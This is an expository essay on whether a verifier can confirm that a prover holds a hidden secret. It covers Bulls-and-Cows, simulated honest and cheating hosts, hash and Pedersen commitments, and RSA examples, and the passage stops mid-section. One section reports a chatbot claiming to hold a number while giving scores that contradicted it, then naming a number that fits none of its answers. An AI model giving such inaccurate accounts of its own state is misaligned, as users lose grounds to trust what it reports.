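# Can a verifier confirm that an agent holds a hidden secret without learning it?

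## What would have to be shown?

Confirming a hidden secret is a problem in cryptography that also arises in games, auctions and negotiations. One party, the prover, claims to hold a secret. Another, the verifier, wants to check this claim without learning the secret. Usually the secret matters because it affects what the prover will do. For example, a buyer says she has settled on the highest price she will pay, and so will walk away from anything above it. A chatbot says it has thought of a word, and its yes-or-no answers are supposed to follow from that word.

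Cryptographers have had tools for parts of this problem since the 1980s. The main ones are commitments, which fix a value so that the prover cannot change it later, and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. How much these tools help depends on what the prover is claiming, and "I have a secret that settles what I will do" contains several claims.

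### A host with a hidden number

The code-breaking game Bulls-and-Cows is small enough to work through completely. A host privately picks a five-digit number whose digits all differ and whose first digit is not zero. The other player guesses numbers of the same kind, and the host scores each guess with a plus for every digit in the right place and a minus for every digit that is in the secret but in a different place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 because 1, 2, 3 and 5 are in the right place and 8 is not in the secret. The guess 45987 scores −2 because 4 and 5 are in the secret but in different places. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, write the scoring rule as a function f(s, g) of secret s and guess g, and count 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets.

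The host now says, "I have picked a number." A player who takes this at face value is likely to believe four things:

- Existence: at least one number fits the rules and every score the host has given so far.
- Computability: someone could find such a number with a realistic amount of computing.
- Possession: this host has such a number.
- Entailment: the number settles what the host will do next, which in this game means the score it will give.

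Each of these can be true while the next one down is false, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

Cryptographers use a relation to define exactly when a number "fits". A relation is a public test R(x, s) that accepts or rejects a candidate secret s for a public statement x. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, call a value that passes the test a witness for x. In the most common class of relations, witnesses are not much longer than the statement and a computer can run the test quickly. In the number game, x is the record of guesses and scores, and the test checks that s would give every recorded guess its recorded score. If the record holds only the guess 12385 and its score of +4, there are 24 witnesses. Each replaces one digit of the guess with a digit the guess lacks (0, 4, 6, 7 or 9), so there are five possible replacements in each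 of the last four places and four in the first, which can't be zero. Existence means that x has at least one witness, and possession means that the prover has one.

Whether possession is worth proving depends on the public statement x. Before the first guess, the record is empty and all 27,216 numbers are witnesses, so a host that hasn't picked a number can still produce a witness, such as 10234. Even a flawless proof that the host knows "a witness" would not show the player whether the host had made a choice. The public statement has to tie the prover to a particular secret from the start, which is the purpose of a commitment.

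### Easy to check, hard to find

In Bulls-and-Cows, there is little difference between a witness existing and someone being able to compute it. A laptop can test every candidate in well under a second, so anyone with a laptop can find a witness if one exists. Cryptography depends on problems where a correct answer is quick to recognise but infeasible to find.

The basic case is a one-way function, a function F that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Given F(s) for a randomly chosen s, no efficient algorithm finds any input with that output, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43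 × 37 = 1591 with a little thought, but far fewer can find the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same content. Trying the primes in order reaches 37 at the twelfth attempt. When the two primes have several hundred digits each, no computer could get through the list, and nobody has published a method for factoring their product in practical time on an ordinary computer.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A Sudoku grid, for example, can take an evening to fill but only seconds to check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November that the question was still open. Even if the answer is yes,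 that would not by itself provide a method fast enough to use.

Cryptography's guarantees therefore mostly depend on particular problems staying hard, and that condition came under some strain at the end of 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government offices said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The offices did not name the systems. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the one statement from NIST, the agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, names no algorithms. Experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A careful verifier would still want to know which hard problem a given proof depends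 on.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. A good hash function behaves as a one-way function when the input is hard to guess. It is also collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two different texts with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more texts than hashes. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that a short, fast program that contains two such texts and prints them must therefore exist as well, though no human being may be able to write it. *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, sketches such a program for the hash function SHA-512 in a few lines but leaves out most of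 the two strings.

Hash collisions are the clearest case of existence without computability. Suppose the host changes the game and says, "My secret is a pair of different texts with the same SHA-512 hash." The player can be certain that such a pair exists, because there are more possible texts than hashes, but has strong reason to doubt that anyone could produce one. Rogaway's observation also implies that computability has to mean that somebody knows a program that works, since merely requiring a suitable program to exist would be an empty requirement.

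### Having the secret and acting on it

A secret can be computable from an agent's answers without the agent holding it, and this has happened in an actual game. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played Bulls-and-Cows five times against ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot, with a program choosing the guesses. In the fourth game, the chatbot's first six scores left only one possible secret, 73685. When the program guessed it, the chatbot answered +2, although only +5 (all five digits in the right place) was consistent with its earlier scores.

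So a witness existed, 73685, and a laptop had computed it, but the chatbot rejected it after supposedly holding it all along. One could reply that the chatbot was holding another number and scoring badly. It did name one at the end, 34785, but that number contradicts five of its seven scores, including the last, which should have been +2−2. Either way, the chatbot was not holding 73685 and scoring by the rules. The player could have learned this only by asking a seventh question, because the first six answers had looked in order.

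Possession is hard to define because an agent can have information without being able to recite it. Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowledge is an ability to answer some kind of question in a reasonable amount of time. Bellare and Goldreich give a precise version of a similar idea for provers, in which a prover knows a witness if an efficient algorithm could obtain one by using the prover as a component. By this definition, a host can know its number without ever writing it down.

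Suppose the host does hold a number. Whether that number determines an action depends on a rule. A secret s entails an action when, given s, a stated rule f and a public input x, only the action f(s, x) is possible. For example, if the secret is 12345 and the public input is the guess 12385, the scoring rule allows only a score of +4. Without a rule, the secret entails no action. If a host holding 12345 announces that it will end the game when it has had enough, the number doesn't determine when the game will end. It would if the host had announced that it would stop after as many guesses as the last digit of its number, which is five.

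"Possible" in this definition means possible under the rule. A host with 12345 in mind can still say +3, through carelessness or in order to cheat. 12345 still entails +4, because entailment is a relation between a secret, a rule, an input and an action. It doesn't depend on whether the host obeys the rule, or on whether anyone has ever picked 12345. To predict the host's next answer, a player must establish possession and entailment for the same number, and must also have some reason to think the host will follow the rule.

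An action can also follow from a secret without identifying it. A player who sees the score +4 does not learn which secret the host has, because 24 secrets are compatible with that score, but the player has still narrowed the candidates from 27,216 to 24. An action that depends on a secret will normally reveal something about it, and no proof technique can undo that once the action is public.

### What follows and what a verifier can work out

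The phrase "without learning it" is ambiguous because of what logicians call the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard formal account, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that such an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent given a large number would therefore know its prime factors, and no security scheme that relies on factoring being hard could work against it. One reason logicians look for other accounts is to reason about adversaries who cannot factor large numbers.

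Halpern and Pucella examine algorithmic knowledge as one alternative. The agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" to any query, and it knows a statement when the algorithm answers "Yes". Take the query "Does the secret begin with a 7?" after the sixth score of the ChatGPT game. The record logically implies that it does. A laptop and a person with a pencil have the same information, but they differ in what they can work out from it. The laptop runs through the candidates and answers "Yes", while the person would probably answer "?" for a long time.

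If the host publishes the hash of a long random string instead of playing the number game, the hash may well leave only one string of that length possible, so the secret follows logically from what the verifier has seen. Her computer still returns "?" to any useful question about the secret, and will do so as long as the hash function resists attack. Cryptographers often mean this computational sense when they say that a verifier learns nothing. Some methods give a stronger guarantee and hide a secret even from an opponent with unlimited computing power, so one has to check which guarantee a method gives. The difference matters in practice because a verifier can store a hash today and attack it with a better algorithm in ten years.

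The prover's computing power is limited too. Aaronson discusses the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1, which was the largest known prime in 2011. Exactly one number fits that description, and a program that tries each candidate in turn is certain to reach it, but no known algorithm provably does so efficiently. If a host's rule were "announce the first prime above my secret", a large enough secret would entail a definite action that the host might never manage to perform. Entailment is useful to a verifier only if the prover can carry out the rule in time.

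### When the verifier already has the secret

Checking is much easier if the verifier already knows the secret, but then there is nothing left to hide from the verifier. In the simplest kind of password check, a website compares what the user types with a copy it already has. Most sites keep only a hash of the password and compare hashes, but the user still sends the password at every login, so the site still receives it. In the number game, a friend who has peeked at the host's slip of paper can work out the right score for every guess and catch the first wrong score.

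Bellare and Goldreich describe a subtler version in which Alice has the only solution to a logical formula and will send it to Bob if he convinces her that he already has it. She could recognise the solution at once, but she worries that Bob may be bluffing to get it from her. Her test must therefore work even against a bluffer who rarely succeeds, which earlier definitions of a proof of knowledge did not ensure.

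The player in Bulls-and-Cows has only the scoring rule, the record so far and the freedom to choose her next guess. She has no copy of the number to compare with, and the host can't show it to her without ending the game.

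## Can an observer tell from the agent's answers alone?

The player can check each new score against the old ones. After t rounds, the numbers that would have produced every recorded score make up the consistent set, which Kocakir and Ugurdag write as

C_t = {s in S : f(s, g_i) = r_i for every i ≤ t}.

Here S is the set of all 27,216 possible numbers, g_i is the i-th guess and r_i is the score the host gave it. Before the first guess, the consistent set is all of S. Each score can only remove numbers from the set, so once it is empty it stays empty.

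Suppose the player opens with 12385 and the host answers +4, which leaves the 24 numbers that differ from 12385 in one digit. The player then guesses one of them, 12345. Only four scores are now possible:

| Score for 12345 | Numbers left | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | 12345 |
| +4 | 4 | 12305, 12365 |
| +3−1 | 4 | 42385, 12384 |
| +3 | 15 | 62385, 10385 |

Any other score, such as +2, would leave the set empty. The player would then know that the host either had not held one number throughout or had scored incorrectly at least once, for example by miscounting, but she would not know which.

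A miscount may also go unnoticed until a later turn, even one the host scores correctly. Suppose the host holds 62385 and mistakenly answers +4 to the second guess instead of +3. Four numbers still fit the record, so nothing looks wrong, but the host's own number is no longer among them. If the player now guesses 12305, the host correctly answers +3. The four remaining numbers allow only +5 or +4, so no number fits the record any more.

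### Hosts with and without a number

Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated four kinds of host to find out how much a player can learn from this check. The committed host draws a number at random before the game and scores every guess against it, while the other three never draw one in advance.

The memoryless host ignores the record. It scores each guess as if a new random number had just come up, so each answer is plausible on its own. For the guess 12345 there are 20 possible scores, but 47% of all numbers would score −2 or −3, so the host gives one of those two almost half the time. It says +5 to any given guess with probability 1 in 27,216, so the player will almost never hear that she has won.

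On every turn, the superposition host picks a random number that fits the record of earlier answers, gives the score that number would produce, and then discards it. People can play this way too. In *Do Our Questions Create the World?*, Horgan recounts a "surprise" version of Twenty Questions that the physicist John Wheeler described to him. One person leaves the room, believing that the others will agree on something for her to guess. They agree on nothing, and each of them thinks of an object only when questioned, making sure it fits all the earlier answers.

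The evil host also reads the record, but it gives whichever score leaves the most numbers possible. If the player opens with 12345, the host answers −2, because 6,864 numbers fit that score, more than fit any other.

In the simulations, the player always guessed a random member of the consistent set, or any random number once the set was empty. By the end of the second turn, the memoryless host had contradicted itself in 12% of its games. That share rose to 52% by the fourth turn, 79% by the fifth and 98% by the sixth, and by the seventh every game contained a contradiction. The first few answers rarely cause a contradiction because thousands of numbers remain and most scores fit at least one of them. An honest host's scores usually leave a single number by about the fifth turn, and by then a memoryless host is very unlikely to give a score that fits.

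Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that respect the record on most turns and ignore it on the rest, with 1,500 games at each level of reliability. Hosts that respected the record on 80% of turns contradicted themselves in 41% of games, compared with 24% at 90% reliability and 12% at 95%. Over six turns, a 95% reliable host ignores the record at least once in about 26% of games (1 − 0.95⁶), so in roughly half of those games the scores it gave happened to cause no contradiction and the check missed the lapse.

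Consistent answers are therefore evidence against a memoryless host. After five turns, all of the committed host's games were still free of contradiction, but only about 21% of the memoryless host's were, so the committed host is nearly five times as likely to get that far without a contradiction. After six turns, it is about fifty times as likely. Consistent answers can't distinguish the committed host from the superposition host, because both are equally likely to give them however long the game lasts.

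### Drawing the number late

That last claim follows from the principle of deferred decisions, which lets a random choice be made when it first matters instead of at the start. McGregor (2020), in *Principle of Deferred Decisions & Stable Matchings*, illustrates it with clock solitaire. The player deals a shuffled pack into 13 piles of four, labelled from ace to king, and takes a card from the king pile. The card's value determines which pile she takes from next, and she wins if she gets through the whole pack. She can get stuck only on the fourth king, so she wins exactly when that king is the last of the 52 cards. Instead of tracing every possible shuffle, we can suppose that each card is chosen at random only as she turns it over, which leaves the odds unchanged. The last card is then equally likely to be any of the 52, so the probability that it is a king is 4/52, or 1/13.

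The same reasoning shows that the superposition host and a committed host produce any given record of guesses and scores with the same probability. |C_t| denotes the number of members of C_t.

1. The committed host draws its number at random from all 27,216. For a given series of guesses, it gives the scores r_1, …, r_t exactly when its number is in C_t. The probability of that is |C_t| / 27,216.
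2. On turn i, the superposition host draws a number at random from C_{i−1}. The members of C_{i−1} that would give the score r_i are exactly the members of C_i. The host therefore gives that score with probability |C_i| / |C_{i−1}|.
3. The probability of the whole series of scores is the product |C_1|/|C_0| × |C_2|/|C_1| × … × |C_t|/|C_{t−1}|. Everything cancels except |C_t| / |C_0|, which is |C_t| / 27,216 again.
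4. The player may choose her guesses in any way she likes, including by tossing coins, but she has only the record to go on. After the same record she makes the same guess with the same probability, whichever host she faces.

In the example above, 15 numbers fit both a score of +4 for 12385 and a score of +3 for 12345. A committed host gives those two scores with probability 15/27,216. The superposition host gives the first score with probability 24/27,216 and then the second with probability 15/24, so its probability of giving both is also 15/27,216.

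Asking for the number at the end doesn't help either. If a committed host chose its number evenly, that number is equally likely to be any of those consistent with all the answers, and the superposition host can pick one of the same numbers at random. If people favour certain numbers when they choose, a superposition host that favours those numbers to the same degree will still match people's behaviour exactly.

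The proof holds for a player of any intelligence or computing power. It does assume that she sees each game only once and cannot rewind the host to try a different question. Cryptographers use the same equivalence in their own proofs. *A Direct Lazy Sampling Proof Technique in Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic* (Metere and Dong, 2023) explains that a program in such a proof can make its random choices "eagerly", all in advance, or "lazily", as it needs them.

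If the host's answers contradict each other, it can't have held one number and scored it properly. Consistent answers don't establish that there was ever a number, though, which limits what anyone can learn by playing against a chatbot. ChatGPT Voice failed the test, but a chatbot that passed could have been making up its number as it went along.

### A host that cheats

The superposition host makes a false claim about having a number but does the player no harm in the game. The evil host does. Kocakir and Ugurdag ran 300 games with each of the three hosts that never contradict themselves, and counted the guesses the player needed:

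| Host | Mean | Standard deviation | Shortest game | Longest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5.92 | 0.98 | 3 | 8 |
| Superposition | 5.92 | 0.98 | 2 | 8 |
| Evil | 8.37 | 0.53 | 7 | 10 |

The evil host made games 41% longer on average, and only two of its 300 games ended before the eighth guess.

The idea comes from Evil Hangman, a common programming exercise that Barbay and Subercaseaux analyse in *The Computational Complexity of Evil Hangman* (2020). In one of their examples, the setter has "run" in mind and the player has uncovered the last two letters. When the player tries R, the setter switches to "pun". When she tries P, the setter switches to "sun", and when she tries S, to "fun". The player has now used up her three misses, and "fun" fits everything the setter has said. PC Gamer's *Absurdle is like Wordle but it fights back* describes a version of Wordle that openly works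 this way.

Barbay and Subercaseaux show that the greedy rule of keeping as many candidates as possible can be a poor way to cheat. In one dictionary of 21 five-letter words, eleven start with A and contain only Bs and Cs after that, and each of the other ten is one letter repeated five times, such as DDDDD. When the player tries A, the greedy setter keeps the eleven words, and the player can then find the answer without a miss by trying B and C. If the setter kept the other ten instead, the player would miss ten times. Finding the best way to cheat is computationally hard in general, even when every word has four letters. The evil host in the simulation used the greedy rule, so a better cheat might well have made the games longer.

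The player can't prove from one game that the host is evil, because an honest host holding the final number would have given the same scores. In *Adversary Arguments*, a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, Jeff Erickson compares this to three-card monte. The dealer hides the queen up his sleeve and turns over a black card whichever one the tourist bets on. If the tourist gives up, the dealer slips the queen under one of the cards and shows him where it "was". Erickson uses such a dealer to prove that certain problems take a minimum amount of work. To find out whether a row of n cards includes a queen, one has to turn over all n, since a dealer who has shown n − 1 black cards can still make the last one a queen or a black card. More generally, a cheating agent can still choose anything its earlier answers haven't settled.

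Over several games the player has a better chance of detecting the evil host, because its games are suspiciously long. At least 90% of the committed host's games ended within seven guesses. Three games in a row that lasted eight or more would therefore happen at most about once in a thousand times with an honest host that drew its numbers at random, and almost every time with the evil host. Unusually hard numbers couldn't explain the long games, because for a player who guesses at random from the consistent set, all numbers without a zero are equally hard, and so are all numbers with one. But this evidence builds up slowly, and a host that cheated only when money was at stake could avoid leaving much of a pattern.

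### Answers that need the secret

Answers alone can show that someone has a secret, but they must be easy to check and infeasible to produce without the secret. Digital signatures are designed to have both properties. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer keeps a private key to herself and can give the matching public key to anyone. She uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

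One of the methods in the standard is RSA, and a toy version with the number 1591 = 43 × 37 shows how it works. The signer publishes 1591 and the exponent 5. Her private key is the exponent 605, which she can calculate because she knows the two primes. It is chosen so that 5 × 605 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 42 × 36. To test her, a verifier picks a number, say 10. The signer raises 10 to the power 605, divides by 1591 and sends back the remainder, which is 396. The verifier accepts 396 because raising it to the power 5 and dividing by 1591 leaves a remainder of 10, and no other number from 0 to 1590 does this.

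With numbers this small, a bluffer could try every answer. With primes of several hundred digits, a bluffer with an ordinary computer has no known practical way to find the right answer, while the verifier's check remains quick. The verifier must choose the number himself, though. Otherwise, a bluffer could start with 396, raise it to the power 5 and announce that 10 was the number he had chosen to sign. Real signature schemes block this trick by hashing the message first, but the verifier must still send a fresh message so that the bluffer can't reuse an old signature he has copied.

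This evidence depends on the assumption that forging is infeasible. NIST does not expect the methods in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and the IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) warns that someone with one could impersonate any signer whose old public key people still trusted. *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues, 2024) describes ML-DSA, a newer scheme based on different mathematics, as "believed to be secure" against quantum computers too. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has since found a theoretical quantum attack on the underlying mathematics, though the attack is far from practical and the current standard remains secure against it.

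In Bulls-and-Cows, the player can't get evidence of this kind because the host has published nothing that singles out its number, whereas a public key leaves only one right answer to each challenge. Until late in the game, several scores are usually consistent with the earlier ones, and a host without a number can find such a score with the same quick search that the player uses to check it.

A much larger game would make the search harder without solving the problem. Stuckman and Zhang prove in *Mastermind is NP-Complete* that, for the similar game Mastermind, deciding whether any code fits a list of scores is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. According to *Playing Mastermind with Many Colors* (2012), Viglietta showed that this holds even with two colours, and that counting the codes that fit is also hard. These results concern the worst cases, and typical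 games may be easier. Where the search is infeasible, a host would struggle to keep changing its code, but the player would also struggle to spot a contradiction before the host named its code at the end. The host could still easily bluff about having chosen in advance by picking a code on hearing the first guess and scoring honestly from then on.

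## What does a commitment fix, and what does hiding keep the verifier from inferring?

A host can publish a commitment to its number before the first guess to show that it did not choose the number later. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, compare this to writing a value on paper, locking the paper in a box with a padlock and handing over the box. The recipient can't read the value without the key, and the sender, who keeps the key, can no longer change it.

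On a computer, a function replaces the box. The committer chooses a value m and a random string r, computes c = Commit(m, r) and publishes c, the commitment. To open it, she reveals the pair (m, r), called an opening of c, and the verifier checks that Commit(m, r) = c. A scheme is hiding if c does not help the verifier work out m. It is binding if the committer cannot open c to two different values.

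Suppose the host in Bulls-and-Cows commits to 12345 before the first guess and opens the commitment after the last. The player checks the opening, then scores all her guesses against 12345 herself. If the opening is valid and her scores match the host's, the host chose 12345 before hearing any guesses and followed the scoring rule throughout. A superposition host, which makes up a consistent number as it goes along, would have to commit to a number at the start and end the game on the same one. If it drew the committed number at random and ignored it while playing, its chance of success would be 1 in 27,216. The same goes for an evil host that keeps changing its number to prolong the game.

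A commitment can also be useful before anyone opens it. Damgård and Nielsen retell a story by the cryptographer Manuel Blum about a divorcing couple, Alice and Bob, who want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the car. Alice commits to a random bit, 0 or 1. Bob then announces his own bit, and Alice opens her commitment. One of them wins if the bits are equal, and the other wins if they differ. Bob can't tailor his bit to Alice's because the commitment hides it, and she can't change hers after hearing his because the commitment is binding. This makes the toss fair as long as one of them chooses at random.

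### Hashing the number

In Bulls-and-Cows, publishing a hash of the secret number would not hide it, although this is the obvious way to commit to a number. The player can hash all 27,216 possible numbers and see which hash matches, which takes about 0.03 seconds at a million hashes a second. Using a hash function that is hard to reverse doesn't prevent this, because the player never has to reverse it.

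Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, defines hiding with a game that makes this failure easy to see. The verifier names two values, and the committer commits to one of them, chosen by a secret coin toss. The verifier sees the commitment and guesses which value it was. The scheme is hiding if no efficient verifier is right noticeably more than half the time. If the commitment is a bare hash, the verifier is right every time, because he can hash both values and compare. The same attack works on any scheme that always turns the same value into the same string, even if there are trillions of possible values. A commitment therefore has to include randomness.

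With a hash function, the randomness comes from a salt, a string of random characters that the committer adds to the value before hashing. If the host adds 128 random bits to its number, a player who wants to test the guess 12345 has to try it with up to 2^128 salts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion hashes a second, testing that one guess would take around ten trillion years.

The parties must also agree where the value ends and the salt begins. Suppose a buyer commits to a maximum price of 900 with a salt that starts "07f3", so the text she hashes starts "90007f3". If the parties haven't fixed the length of the salt, she can later claim that the price was 9000 and the salt started "7f3". The text and the hash are the same in both cases, so she can change her price without attacking the hash function.

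Rotem calculates how much protection a salted hash gives if the hash function behaves like a random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model. Suppose the salt and the hash are both λ bits long and an attacker can compute q hashes. The attacker's chance of winning the hiding game is at most 1/2 + q/(2^λ − q). A cheating committer's chance of finding two openings with different values is at most (q² + 1)/2^λ. With λ = 128 and about a trillion hashes (2^40), the chance of winning the hiding game exceeds 1/2 by at most about 1/2^88, and the cheating committer's chance of success is at most about 1 in 280 trillion.

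The committer has an easier task than someone attacking the hiding, who must find one particular salt. She needs only two of her own hashes that match and belong to different values, and q hashes give her about q²/2 pairs. At 2^64 hashes, the bound on her chance of success exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. SHA-256's 256-bit output raises that threshold to about 2^128 hashes.

No actual hash function is random, so these figures are accurate only to the extent that the hash function in use behaves like a random one. Rotem notes that researchers have built contrived schemes that are provably secure in the random oracle model but provably insecure with every real hash function. A proof in the model at least shows that an attacker would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function used.

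### Perfect and computational guarantees

Hiding and binding each come in a perfect form, which holds against unlimited computing power, and a computational form, which holds only against someone with realistic computing power.

| | Perfect | Computational |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Every value produces each possible commitment with the same probability. | The probabilities may differ, but no efficient algorithm can tell commitments to two values apart with more than a negligible advantage. |
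| Binding | No commitment has openings to two different values. | Such commitments may exist, but no efficient algorithm finds one together with both openings, except with negligible probability. |

As in the definition of a one-way function, a "negligible" probability is one that shrinks rapidly as n grows, but n is now a security setting such as key length. Damgård and Nielsen warn that such a definition describes what happens as n increases. A scheme can satisfy it and still be easy to break at the value of n someone actually uses.

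They give an example of perfect binding based on RSA. The toy key from the signature example, with modulus 1591 and exponent 5, shows how it works. To commit to the bit 0, the committer chooses a random even number below 1591, and to commit to 1 she chooses an odd one. Suppose she picks 396 to commit to 0. She raises it to the power 5, divides by 1591 and publishes the remainder, 10. No other number from 0 to 1590 gives 10, so she can never open this commitment to an odd number, however powerful her computer. She can commit to a longer value one binary digit at a time.

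The hiding is only computational, because a verifier who factors 1591 into 43 × 37 can work back from 10 to 396 and see that it is even. When the primes are too large for that, learning whether the number is even or odd is still no easier than recovering the number itself. Damgård and Nielsen cite a proof that any efficient method for guessing the last binary digit slightly better than a coin toss can be turned into an efficient method for recovering the whole number.

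A salted hash is binding and hiding only against parties with limited computing power. With 27,216 possible numbers and 128-bit salts, there are about 2^143 texts to hash and 2^256 possible hashes, so an honestly made commitment almost certainly has just one opening. But hundreds of millions of pairs of texts with the same hash probably exist, and binding relies on nobody being able to find one.

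### A Pedersen commitment by hand

The best-known commitment with perfect hiding comes from Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*. A small version uses remainders after division by p = 23. The powers of 2 then run 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and start again, so there are 11 different ones. Because the pattern repeats after 11 steps, only the remainder of an exponent after division by 11 matters. The scheme fixes two of these numbers in public, g = 2 and h = 3, and the commitment to a value m with randomness r is

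c = g^m × h^r mod 23,

where "mod 23" means that only the remainder counts.

Suppose a buyer wants to commit to the highest price she will pay, in whole thousands of dollars from 0 to 10. Her limit is 5, and she draws r = 4 at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10. She computes 2^5 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, and 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. She then multiplies 9 by 12 to get 108, which leaves 16 when divided by 23, and publishes 16.

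A seller who tries every possibility will find that 5 with r = 4 gives 16. He will also find that 7 with r = 1 gives 16, since 2^7 leaves 13 and 13 × 3 = 39 leaves 16. In fact, every limit from 0 to 10 has an r that fits:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

This holds for every commitment, not only 16. Because h = 3 is the eighth power of g = 2, the commitment equals 2^(m + 8r). Since 16 = 2^4, an opening of 16 has to satisfy m + 8r = 4, counting in remainders after division by 11. Because 11 is prime, we can divide by 8 in this arithmetic, and we do so by multiplying by 7, since 7 × 8 = 56 leaves remainder 1. Each m therefore has exactly one solution, r = 7 × (4 − m). For any other commitment, only the 4 changes. In general, according to lecture slides from TU Graz, a unique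 r connects each message to each commitment. The buyer draws r at random, so whatever her limit is, each of the 11 possible commitments has probability 1/11. The commitment therefore gives the seller no information about her limit, even if he has unlimited computing power.

If the buyer later wants to pretend that her limit was 7, she needs the matching r. The exponent that turns g into h is called the discrete logarithm of h, and here it is 8. Write it as a. If someone has two openings of the same commitment, (m, r) and (m′, r′), then m + ar = m′ + ar′, and so

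a = (m − m′) / (r′ − r).

For the openings (5, 4) and (7, 1), this is (−2)/(−3), or 2/3. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 4 here, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so the answer is 8. Anyone who finds two openings with different values has therefore computed the discrete logarithm. This is easy with only 11 exponents to try. In groups of the size used in practice, nobody has published a way to do it in realistic time on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could, as Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution*.

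Conversely, a buyer who knows that a = 8 can open 16 to any limit she likes. Slides from the University of Texas at Austin give the formula for switching to a new value, r′ = r + (m − m′)/a. Pedersen therefore requires that nobody know the logarithm of h, and suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h or that the participants generate them with a coin-tossing protocol. Another common method is to derive h by hashing a public phrase, so that nobody can build in a known exponent.

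If only one seller needs convincing, he can choose h himself. Knowing the logarithm of h won't help him read the commitment, since every value still fits. The buyer must check that h isn't 1, though. If it were, h^r would equal 1 for every r, and she would be publishing 2^m with no randomness. This arrangement persuades only the seller, because once the buyer has opened 16 to 5, a seller who knows the logarithm could show a judge the opening (7, 1) and claim that she had sent it.

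The choice between perfect hiding and perfect binding also depends on how long each needs to last. Binding usually has to hold only until the opening. If someone builds a machine in twenty years that computes discrete logarithms, the owner of an unopened Pedersen commitment could open it to a different value, but its contents would remain secret. The owner of an unopened RSA commitment still couldn't change it, but anyone who had kept a copy could read it.

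### Why no ordinary scheme is perfect on both counts

Pedersen's scheme hides the committed value perfectly but binds the committer only computationally, while the RSA scheme binds perfectly and hides only computationally. No ordinary commitment scheme can do both perfectly.

1. Let c be a commitment that the committer might publish for m. Then some r gives Commit(m, r) = c, so a random commitment to m equals c with a probability greater than zero.
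2. Because the scheme hides perfectly, a random commitment to m′ equals c with the same probability, which is therefore also greater than zero.
3. So there is some r′ with Commit(m′, r′) = c.
4. The commitment c now has one opening to m and another to m′, which means that the scheme does not bind perfectly.

A committer with unlimited time can find r′ by trying every possibility. Damgård and Nielsen explain that the result also covers schemes in which the two parties exchange many messages, as long as each sees everything the other sends, because the full record of messages can replace c. The argument fails if the channel between them is noisy, since the committer doesn't know exactly what the verifier received and so can't tell which alternative opening would match it. It also fails when a value is spread among many parties who do not all see the same messages.

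In an ordinary two-party scheme, at least one side's protection depends on a problem being hard to solve. Solutions to that problem are quick to check, because anyone can run Commit on a proposed opening. A practical method for solving every problem with quickly checkable solutions would therefore break the hiding or the binding of every such scheme. Pedersen makes a similar observation about secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret among several people so that, for example, any three of them can recover it. If no dealer could hand out inconsistent shares, however much computing power it had, two shareholders could find the secret by guessing a third share until one passed the public check.

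Sending quantum particles doesn't remove the limit. Mayers proved this in *Unconditionally secure quantum bit commitment is impossible*, and Lo and Chau proved it independently in *Why quantum bit commitment and ideal quantum coin tossing are impossible*. Relativistic schemes avoid the limit by also assuming that no signal travels faster than light. In *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016) kept a bit committed for a day by splitting each party into two agents seven kilometres apart, who had to answer before a message could pass between them.

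### What the verifier can infer before the opening

The buyer has published the commitment 16 and announced her rule: buy at any price up to her limit and walk away from anything higher. The seller asks for 6 thousand dollars. Under the rule, she walks away if her limit is 5 and buys if it is 7. Since 16 has an opening to each of these values, neither action follows from the commitment, the rule and the price.

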